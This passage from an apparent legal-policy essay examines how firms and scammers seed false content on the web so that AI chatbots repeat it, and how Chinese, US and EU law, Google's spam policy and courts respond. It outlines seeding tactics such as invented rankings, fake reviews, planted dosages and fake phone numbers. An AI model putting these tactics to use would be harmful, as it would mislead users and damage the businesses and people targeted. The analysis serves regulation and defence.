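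The Beijing case shows most clearly how such a firm works. 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) describes an inspection of Baifu Technology's offices on 21 May. Officials found six plaques, one naming the company the most influential brand in Chinese GEO. Baifu said it had bought them for 2,400 yuan. Its staff used the chatbots Doubao and Yuanbao to turn clients' material into articles, then passed these to intermediaries who placed them around the web. Contracts promised a place in the top three or top five of AI search results, and nobody at Baifu checked whether the articles were true. The company apologised, but said the matter concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

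These fines are small. Fifty thousand yuan is less than a firm would earn in three months from two clients paying the highest reported subscription price for GEO. In April, Xiao's newspaper examined more than 1,000 links that Chinese models had cited and found clear signs of GEO in over 30% of them. More than 80% of that GEO content had invented authorities, data or reviews. Three penalties in seven months are unlikely to deter many firms in a trade of this size. An advertising company told the newspaper that enquiries from clients had risen after the broadcast. According to 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), firms that used to offer to influence models' answers now sell "source management" and more accurate brand recognition.

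Industry bodies are also working on voluntary standards. Early in 2026, a research institute under China's industry ministry met with more than 20 companies, universities and research bodies to discuss forged sources and possible credibility ratings for GEO services. GALA lists this among the responses to the broadcast, but some of it seems to have begun earlier. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, adds that the China Advertising Association and the social platform Xiaohongshu have started standards and enforcement work. Jiemian's *In China, a new market is emerging to engineer AI's answers* reports that technology firms and industry groups have called for GEO based on credible content. Firms that depend on fake reviews can ignore all of this, although a published standard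 might help a regulator argue that a careful company would have checked its articles.

### Chen and Zhu's argument

In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), the competition-law scholars Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi of Nankai University try to distinguish optimisation from poisoning. They treat promotion with true, checkable information as ordinary competition, so a company doesn't break the law just because it publishes often or because chatbots recommend it. They say regulators should ask whether the content is true, whether the company spread it by fair means, whether readers can recognise it as promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or harms competition. A campaign can fail this test without saying anything clearly false, for instance by repeating a few selected advantages until a chatbot gives a one-sided picture.

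A company that invents a ranking can be guilty of false publicity even if no chatbot repeats it and no customer falls for it. It also doesn't matter if the product appears in only some of a chatbot's answers. The chatbots' answers still affect the penalty, because they show how far the claim spread and how much harm it did.

This reading is sensible because it judges seeders on what they did. A regulator can compare 187 claimed cases with a law firm's files in an afternoon, whereas proving that the number changed a chatbot's recommendations could take weeks of testing. The selective campaign is much harder to deal with, since most advertising leaves out a product's faults. Chen and Zhu accept that regulators would have to judge such campaigns on the evidence in each case. Ge (2026), in *论生成式引擎优化的经济法规制*, suggests testing GEO for truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. A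 proportionality test might help with one-sided campaigns, but it also gives officials a lot of discretion over true statements.

Chen and Zhu divide liability according to how much control each party in the chain had, what it gained, what it could foresee and how far it was at fault. Clients who order invented figures, or knowingly let a vendor invent them, should usually carry the main responsibility. Vendors who make up figures themselves, or knowingly help a client do so, can't escape liability by calling their work a technical service. A platform's duties depend on its legal status and its ability to manage what people post. On this view, the Guangzhou regulator would also need to look at what the two law firms knew, and the firms could face professional discipline.

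Punishing the seeder doesn't remove the false claim from other sites, caches or later answers. Chen and Zhu therefore want a penalised company to contact the platforms that copied its articles, and regulators to test chatbots repeatedly before deciding that the correction has worked. They don't expect the claim to disappear from every answer, which a company with no control over the models couldn't ensure.

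### Unfair competition and interference

An AI company may also claim that a seeder has harmed its product. Xiao reports that the Beijing regulator thought Baifu's conduct had interfered with the normal operation of AI search. Cheng Nian, a lawyer quoted in the same article, links this to Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which covers interference with other companies' online products. In Cheng's view, a GEO firm can break this rule without touching a platform's code, by polluting the information the AI draws on and so making it less neutral.

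Chen and Zhu require more proof, because a wrong citation doesn't by itself show that anyone obstructed or damaged the answer engine. They say the accuser must prove what technical methods the seeder used and how those methods affected the engine. Since one bad answer isn't enough, they suggest combining tests repeated over time with unusual citation records and logs of what the seeder posted and when.

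Their version seems preferable. If polluting a chatbot's sources were enough to break the interference rule, the rule could cover almost any unwelcome article. That is dangerous in a country where officials can describe political opinions as poison. The Beijing fine also only weakly supports Cheng's reading, since 每日经济新闻 reports that false publicity under Article 9 was a ground for the fine, and the invented market share would have been enough to establish that ground.

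GEO firms produce some of the evidence Chen and Zhu want, so it may be easier to get than it sounds. According to 北京青年报, a typical firm asks chatbots about a client before and after a campaign, and considers the job basically done once the brand appears in the answers. Since the broadcast, some clients have also asked firms to keep logs of their work. With these records, an investigator would know which articles to look for and which questions to repeat, although the firm's tests may be too few to rule out chance.

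A Chinese court has protected a platform against two companies that never interfered with its software. *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* describes the companies' tool, which wrote several hundred words of fake personal experience in the style of a particular social platform, identified by Xiao as Xiaohongshu. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that the platform's body of authentic posts was a legally protected competitive interest. It found that the companies had not taken reasonable care and ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan. An AI developer could try the same argument against the makers of GEO software. But Xiaohongshu requires users to share real experiences and spent years building its collection of posts, while the open web has no such rule and no owner.

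The FTC brought a similar case against Rytr, an American AI writing service that could generate detailed customer reviews. In 2024 it banned Rytr from offering the feature, but it withdrew the order a year later, partly because it thought the ban burdened AI innovation. English law has no general wrong of unfair competition, so an answer engine's operator there would have to rely on something else, such as breach of contract or the computer-misuse laws, which don't apply well to most seeding.

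### Fraud

Fraud law fits the Dark Sourcery scammers, who planted false customer-service numbers, better than any advertising rule does. American prosecutors would have to prove a scheme to obtain money or property through important falsehoods, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate communications such as the internet. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Neder v. United States* (1999), they would not have to prove that anyone relied on the falsehoods or suffered damage.

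The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it. A representation counts even if the person submits it to a system that responds without human involvement. A scammer who puts a fake airline phone number on a university's website could therefore be guilty before any chatbot reads the page.

Fraud law differs between EU countries. In Germany, ordinary fraud requires a lie that misleads a person and causes a financial loss, although attempts are also criminal. A separate offence of computer fraud applies when someone causes a loss by using false data to influence the result of data processing. But Dark Sourcery fits the ordinary offence better, because the caller, not the chatbot, hands over the card details.

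### Defamation

A person who sues over a seeded lie must usually show that it was about them, that it damaged their reputation and that someone else read it. A crawler doesn't count as a reader, so if no human has visited the page, the person may have no case until a chatbot repeats the lie to someone.

The author can then be liable for the repetition as well. American and English courts can hold people responsible for repetition they intended or should have expected. This rule normally helps claimants whose critics spoke to journalists, but it applies even more clearly to seeding, because the purpose of seeding is to get a model to repeat the text. An honest author who never thought about chatbots has a stronger defence, at least while such repetition remains hard to foresee.

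English claimants must also prove serious harm to their reputation, and companies must show serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this depends on the statement's actual impact, not just on how bad the words sound. Repeated tests showing that a chatbot often gives the false claim would be useful evidence. In the United States, public figures must instead prove that the author knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. This protects people who make honest mistakes, but not a vendor hired to invent a scandal about a client's rival.

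### Undeclared work for a foreign government

FARA, the US law on foreign agents, applies to Clock Tower X's work for Israel even if every article is true and no chatbot ever cites one. Prosecutors must show that someone acted within the United States at a foreign principal's request or direction and, for political work, that they intended or expected to influence the American public or government. A contract that promises "GPT framing results" would be strong evidence of that intent. Criminal punishment also requires a willful violation.

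Registered agents must put a conspicuous notice on the material they distribute, naming the foreign principal. It is debatable whether a line at the foot of a web page is conspicuous, and the duty doesn't apply when a chatbot repeats the text. Lawmakers could require a notice in every article's opening paragraph, where a model would be more likely to include it, but the model might still leave it out. Enforcement has also become less likely since February 2025, when the US attorney general told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

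Under the UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began in July 2025, people who agree with a foreign power to influence British politics must register, but a public statement doesn't trigger the duty if readers can easily tell that it comes from that power. A hidden campaign may also amount to foreign interference, an offence under the National Security Act 2023 that carries up to 14 years in prison. For a seeding campaign, prosecutors would typically have to prove a misleading statement, a link to a foreign power and an intention to interfere, for instance with how people vote. They wouldn't have to prove that the interference succeeded.

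The EU has no equivalent general register, although the European Commission proposed common rules in 2023. The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires paid political messages to identify their sponsor and bans those from non-EU sponsors in the three months before an election. It covers messages designed and likely to influence a vote, so paid articles written for chatbots could qualify without proof that they changed any answers.

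### Google's spam policy

A search company can act against seeders without going to court. In May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The earlier wording mentioned only attempts to rank content highly, as Schwartz points out in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google presented the change as a clarification of existing rules.

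Google's spam policies ban several methods that GEO firms use: mass-producing pages mainly to influence rankings, hiding text from human visitors, and buying articles with links that raise another site's ranking, unless the links carry a label that prevents this. Google looks for violations with automated systems and sometimes human reviewers. It can lower a site in its results or remove it, but these policies don't include fines. Disappearing from Google may well cost a company that depends on search traffic more than 50,000 yuan, while a vendor with hundreds of disposable websites has less to lose.

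Google's spam policy protects Google Search, not other companies' chatbots. It also doesn't depend on whether a page is true. A thousand accurate but useless pages can break the rules, while a single false article on an ordinary website may not match any of the practices Google lists, even if it falls under the broad new definition. The policy is also weak on forum comments, since Google's examples of spam comments contain links, but a seeder who wants a chatbot to mention a brand doesn't need one.

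EU law has limited a related rule, Google's 2024 site reputation policy. The policy covers established sites that publish other people's material mainly to help that material rank higher, as when an educational site hosts sponsored reviews of payday loans. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was using the policy to demote publishers unfairly, in breach of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms. Since 30 August 2026, penalties under the policy have not affected results shown to people in the European Economic Area. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that, for those users, its systems may instead rank the section containing such material separately from the rest of the site.

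The penalty for a seeder who rents space on a respected site therefore depends on the searcher's location, not the site's. For searches made in the European Economic Area, the page can still lose the benefit of the site's reputation but escapes the further penalty. For searches made elsewhere, that penalty still applies. Google complains that applying the DMA too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. That is a fair concern, but Google also competes with publishers for advertising money, which is a good reason for someone else to check which pages it calls manipulation. The change does not affect the rest of the spam policies, including the new wording on AI answers.

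### Free speech and foreign seeders

A US law against all seeding would almost certainly be struck down, because it would cover even a manufacturer's accurate specifications and an essayist who hopes that future models will learn from his work. A ban limited to falsehoods would also be vulnerable, since the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Governments can still ban misleading advertising, and the First Amendment generally doesn't protect fraud or defamation. False political claims are therefore the hardest to prohibit. An American who floods the web with untrue stories about a war, without acting for anyone else, may be doing nothing illegal.

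Disclosure rules are more likely than bans to survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld FARA's labelling requirements for foreign political films. But the Court has also protected the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets, so it might strike down a law that forced everyone who writes content aimed at chatbots to give their name.

European courts allow more restrictions if they are necessary and proportionate. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a temporary ban on RT France, stressing the channel's support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That reasoning concerns a state-controlled outlet in wartime and would not easily apply to a private citizen with a misleading blog.

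A seeder abroad may never face a court, even for breaking the law. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two RT employees over secret payments of almost $10 million to an American company to publish videos, but could not arrest either of them. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) doesn't cover a contractor who does all the work overseas. Scammers can move to new phone numbers and websites faster than police in two countries can exchange evidence.

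Governments can more easily reach the domestic people and services that foreign seeders rely on, such as contractors, advertising agencies, banks and web hosts, than the seeders themselves. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains used by the Russian Doppelgänger campaign under money-laundering and trademark laws. The seizure cut readers off from those addresses but couldn't remove copies that crawlers had already made.

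## What the law requires of developers and operators

Someone harmed by a seeded claim will often find it easier to sue the company behind the chatbot than the person who planted the text. The outcome then depends largely on whether the chatbot's answer counts as the company's own statement, because many legal systems protect a company that displays what other people have published but not one that makes a false statement itself.

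### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house's online shop produced an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google shows above its links. The search combined the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious practices, trapped customers in subscriptions and often changed its name. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publisher.

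The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. The publisher and one of its subsidiaries then won a preliminary injunction from the Munich Regional Court I. The published judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May, though some news reports, including *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), date the ruling to 12 June.

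German law treats an ordinary search engine as only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists, which means it has to act once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court held Google directly responsible for the overview because the AI had written an answer in its own words, organised it under its own headings and advised readers what to do. Above all, the overview linked the publisher to companies that none of the cited pages connected with it. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the result. The court also saw less reason to protect overviews than search results, since people can navigate the web without them.

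Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a publisher is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages that make sense without the article inside. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

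The injunction forbids Google from repeating the listed accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It doesn't award damages. A German court can order someone to stop making a statement without finding them at fault, but damages usually require fault.

The ruling isn't final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar conclusions by courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different laws. The Hamm case may matter most, because the court there allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which German procedure doesn't permit in preliminary injunction cases.

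### When the false claim is already on the web

The AI seems to have mixed up several businesses, and nobody suggested that anyone had planted the accusations against the publisher. A seeded lie is already on a web page, and the AI's answer may summarise it accurately. The court's main reason for calling the overview Google's own statement would then not apply. The judges also worried that victims would have nobody else to sue, since no website had made the accusations. The victim of a seeded lie can at least sue the person who planted it, if they can find out who that is.

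Other parts of the judgment would still help such a victim. Google had cited customer reviews to support some of the accusations, such as the claim that the shop ignored written complaints. The court held that Google had adopted these accusations by rewording them, even if they came from reviews. It also put the burden on Google to show that they were credible, and held that reviews by unknown users weren't enough. On this reasoning, an operator couldn't defend a damaging claim by pointing to 13 posts from a GEO vendor.

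That would be a demanding rule. The court thought Google could at least compare its overviews with the pages behind them, which would catch a mix-up between two companies. But that check would not catch a lie that an overview summarized accurately. To catch that, the operator would have to judge whether its sources were reliable, and there is no trusted record of most small businesses to check those sources against.

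The court considered whether an operator has to check an answer only after someone complains, but didn't decide, because the publisher had complained. Such a rule seems a fair compromise for seeded claims, since an operator can't investigate every criticism of every company in advance but can investigate one that somebody disputes. But victims may not know what answers other people get from a chatbot, so a good deal of harm could happen before anyone complains.

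Operators could also reduce their risk by quoting a page and identifying its source. The output would then be closer to an ordinary search result, and readers could see, for example, that an accusation came from an anonymous reviewer.

### Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. But a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as one of its providers. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that the section offers no protection for AI-generated content. Their view is convincing when a model has invented an accusation, because nobody else provided it.

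Responsibility is harder to assign when a chatbot repeats a seeded accusation. If it quotes the planted page word for word, the information clearly comes from someone else. If it paraphrases the page, its operator can argue that the paraphrase adds nothing defamatory. American courts have often asked whether a website materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and light editing usually doesn't meet that test. The victim can respond that the chatbot selected this claim over others, removed the author's name and presented the claim as established fact. The victim's argument is strongest when the chatbot omits signs that the source is unreliable, as DuckDuckGo's summary did with the satirical story about Trump's death.

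American law may therefore protect an operator better when a seeder planted a false claim than when the model made it up. The operator might keep that protection even after someone complains. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied Section 230 even when a company knew that a user's post was false and left it online. A German search engine that received such a complaint would have to act if the violation was obvious.

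### Defamation suits in the United States

OpenAI won the first American AI defamation suit to get past a motion to dismiss. Radio host Mark Walters sued the company in Georgia after ChatGPT suggested to a user that Walters was embezzling from a gun rights group (Brown and Hummel, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, 2024). The court let the case continue in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. It found that the user had seen warnings about ChatGPT's accuracy, and that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer was likely to be false.

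In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google to go ahead. The suit lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including false reports of criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault, some with invented sources. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, pointed out that the Georgia court in that case had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. In Starbuck's case, nobody had yet established which disclaimers users saw. Starbuck had also complained publicly since 2023 and written twice to Google's lawyers before the first of the 22 statements.

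At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so this ruling doesn't mean that Starbuck is likely to win. The judge accepted, for now, a Google chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a number the chatbot may well have made up too. As a public figure, Starbuck will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. His complaints could be important here. Soon after he sued, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) noted that continuing to publish false statements after learning about them might be enough to show actual malice.

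James Keene, a former FBI operative, has a similar case against Google in a federal court in Illinois. AI Overviews displayed claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In January 2026 Google argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't believe the overviews conveyed facts, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge let part of the case proceed in September, treating whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed question. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that Google privately apologised to him but that false overviews kept appearing until late September.

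The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may be a better test of how much care an operator has to take. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company sued in March 2025 because an AI Overview contained the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it. Nobody has reported a judgment on the merits. Unless the courts treat the company as a public figure, it may have to prove only negligence. In a suit over a seeded lie, a plaintiff trying to prove negligence could point to years of published research showing that strangers can plant text in answers, but would still have to show that a reasonable operator would have caught that particular lie.

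### A planted dosage and the EU's AI Act

Defamation law protects reputations, so it doesn't help people harmed in other ways by a false answer. Suppose someone selling a painkiller posts on several health forums, under different names, that the safe daily dose is twice the real limit. A chatbot repeats the claim, and a man who follows its advice damages his liver. The European Union has three laws that might apply to his case, two meant to prevent such harm and one to compensate for it.

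The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three that mentions data poisoning. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or use inputs designed to make the model make mistakes.

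The wording fits a hidden backdoor better than the painkiller posts. The seller was allowed to post on the forums, but nobody authorised him to alter a chatbot's answers, so a court could read "unauthorised" either way. A page that the chatbot finds through search might count as an input designed to cause a mistake. The provider's defences must suit the risks, but the article doesn't require them to stop every attack.

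The article probably doesn't apply to this chatbot. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, so a general chatbot doesn't qualify just because people ask it about medicine. A program sold to hospitals for calculating doses could qualify as a medical device. Even for such a program, the duty hasn't started, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

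The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document how they built and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

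Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories use the code's documentation form to describe what they did to detect unsuitable data sources. The safety chapter lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess. This mainly concerns models that distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, so one wrong dosage would hardly qualify. A developer could probably follow the whole code without checking whether the forum posts were true.

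The AI Act wouldn't compensate the injured man either. He could complain to a market surveillance authority, but he would have to claim compensation under another law. LG München I likewise found that the Act's complaints procedure doesn't replace ordinary legal claims.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess risks at least once a year, including risks to public health, elections and people's wellbeing. They must also consider how those risks are affected by "intentional manipulation" of their service, a phrase that describes content seeding quite well. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

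These duties already cover at least one answer engine, Google's AI Overviews. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in 2023, along with Microsoft's Bing. In March 2024 the Commission asked both companies how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false answers and the automated manipulation of services.

It is less clear whether the special rules apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. But a service doesn't have to follow the rules until four months after the Commission designates it, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. The painkiller posts could therefore raise a question under Article 34 if the answer appeared in an AI Overview, but not if it came from a chatbot the Commission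 hadn't designated.

Even for Google, one false dosage wouldn't prove a breach, because the Commission would look at whether the company had assessed the danger of planted medical advice and taken reasonable steps against it. This test suits seeding better than a rule about individual answers, since no operator can block every planted page. But companies write their own risk assessments, and a company can describe a danger at length without doing much about it.

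The DSA also protects companies that only store other people's content, as long as they remove illegal material once they know about it. The Munich court refused to apply this protection to the overview because Google was doing more than storing content.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The man's best chance of compensation may be the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

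The new EU directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. Earlier EU law had left this uncertain. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business. A major update can count as a new product, so a company can't keep a chatbot under the old rules indefinitely just by releasing it before the deadline.

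The biggest obstacle to a product liability claim is that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's operator can argue that the same reasoning applies when the chatbot gives a false dosage.

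The man could answer that his complaint is about the software as well as the sentence it produced. A newspaper prints a fixed text, whereas a chatbot selects its sources and composes an answer to his question, and a flaw in that process could be a defect. This argument seems strong if the company advertises the chatbot for health questions and lets a few forum posts outweigh official guidance. It is weaker if the chatbot quoted the posts accurately and gave their source. National courts, and eventually the Court of Justice, will have to decide.

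The man would face a similar difficulty in the United States. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, because product liability law didn't cover the book's ideas. In 2025, however, a Florida judge allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design.

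If the European court treats this as a software problem, it must ask whether the chatbot was as safe as people are entitled to expect. It has to consider foreseeable uses, which clearly include asking about medicines, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. But planting a forum post doesn't involve breaking into anything, so it may not count as a cybersecurity failure, and the man might do better to argue that the chatbot was unsafe because it relied on the wrong sources. A warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't be enough to make a defective product safe.

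The company might argue that the chatbot was safe at release and that the seller planted the posts later. This defence fails if the defect comes from an update or a connected digital service that the company controls, which could well include its search system. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with existing scientific knowledge, but that would be hard to believe after the *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation in training data.

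Under Article 13, the company's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act, here the seller's, together cause an injury. If the man showed that the chatbot was defective, the company would have to compensate him in full and then try to recover money from the seller. He would not have to find an anonymous seeder himself. He might receive less or nothing if his own carelessness contributed to the injury, for example if he had read the correct limit on the packet and ignored it.

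The man would normally struggle to prove his claim, because the company holds the records. If he presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company may try to rebut these presumptions.

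The directive covers individuals only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It excludes purely financial losses, so a traveller who gives card details to a scammer after a chatbot supplies a fake airline number can't use it to recover the stolen money. The Munich publisher couldn't have used it either, because companies can't claim and the directive doesn't cover harm to a reputation.

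### Transparency, records and correction

The AI Act's training-data summaries will be of limited use to someone like the injured man. Under the Commission's template, large developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. He might learn that a health forum was in the training data, but not whether the painkiller posts were. Since January 2026, California has also required developers to publish high-level summaries of their datasets, which have the same limitation.

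A full list of pages would be more useful to investigators, but it would also show seeders which sites get past a developer's filters. It would be better to let courts and approved researchers search the data under confidentiality rules. The DSA already gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest platforms. Developers could reasonably object to handing over their whole training sets, but answering specific searches would reveal much less.

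For the retrieval route, records matter more than summaries. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers to keep those logs for at least six months. The Act does not require this of general answer engines. If operators recorded the model version and the passages used for each answer, an investigator could rerun the man's question without the planted posts. The product liability rules give companies some reason to keep such records, since a company with nothing to disclose may struggle to rebut a presumption against it. But a company could also decide that having no records is safer than having damaging ones, so a legal minimum for record-keeping would help.

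Such logs would contain very private questions about illness, money and relationships. A sensible rule might require operators to store them separately from users' names, delete them after a few months, and preserve the relevant ones when someone complains. Keeping logs for six months might still be too short for an illness that develops slowly.

EU data protection law already lets individuals demand that companies correct false personal data about them, but LG München I confirmed that the publisher couldn't use this right because it wasn't a natural person. Nobody could use it to correct a false dosage either, because a dosage isn't about any particular person. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go further. They require providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. In a country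 that censors political opinions, providers can also end up removing true statements from a model's answers to meet the same duty.

A narrower duty could cover false claims that put people's health or money at risk. The operator would have to investigate any complaint that included evidence, block the false claim quickly and test the correction with differently worded questions. In the Munich case, Google showed that the overview had changed, but the answers kept varying, so the court still saw a risk that the accusations would return.

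Companies could abuse a correction duty to suppress criticism, since an operator worried about being sued might block an accurate page without checking it carefully. The DSA addresses a similar problem by requiring platforms that remove a post to give its author reasons and a way to appeal. Operators could do the same when they exclude a page, but they would first have to tell its author, who might not know that the chatbot had stopped using it.
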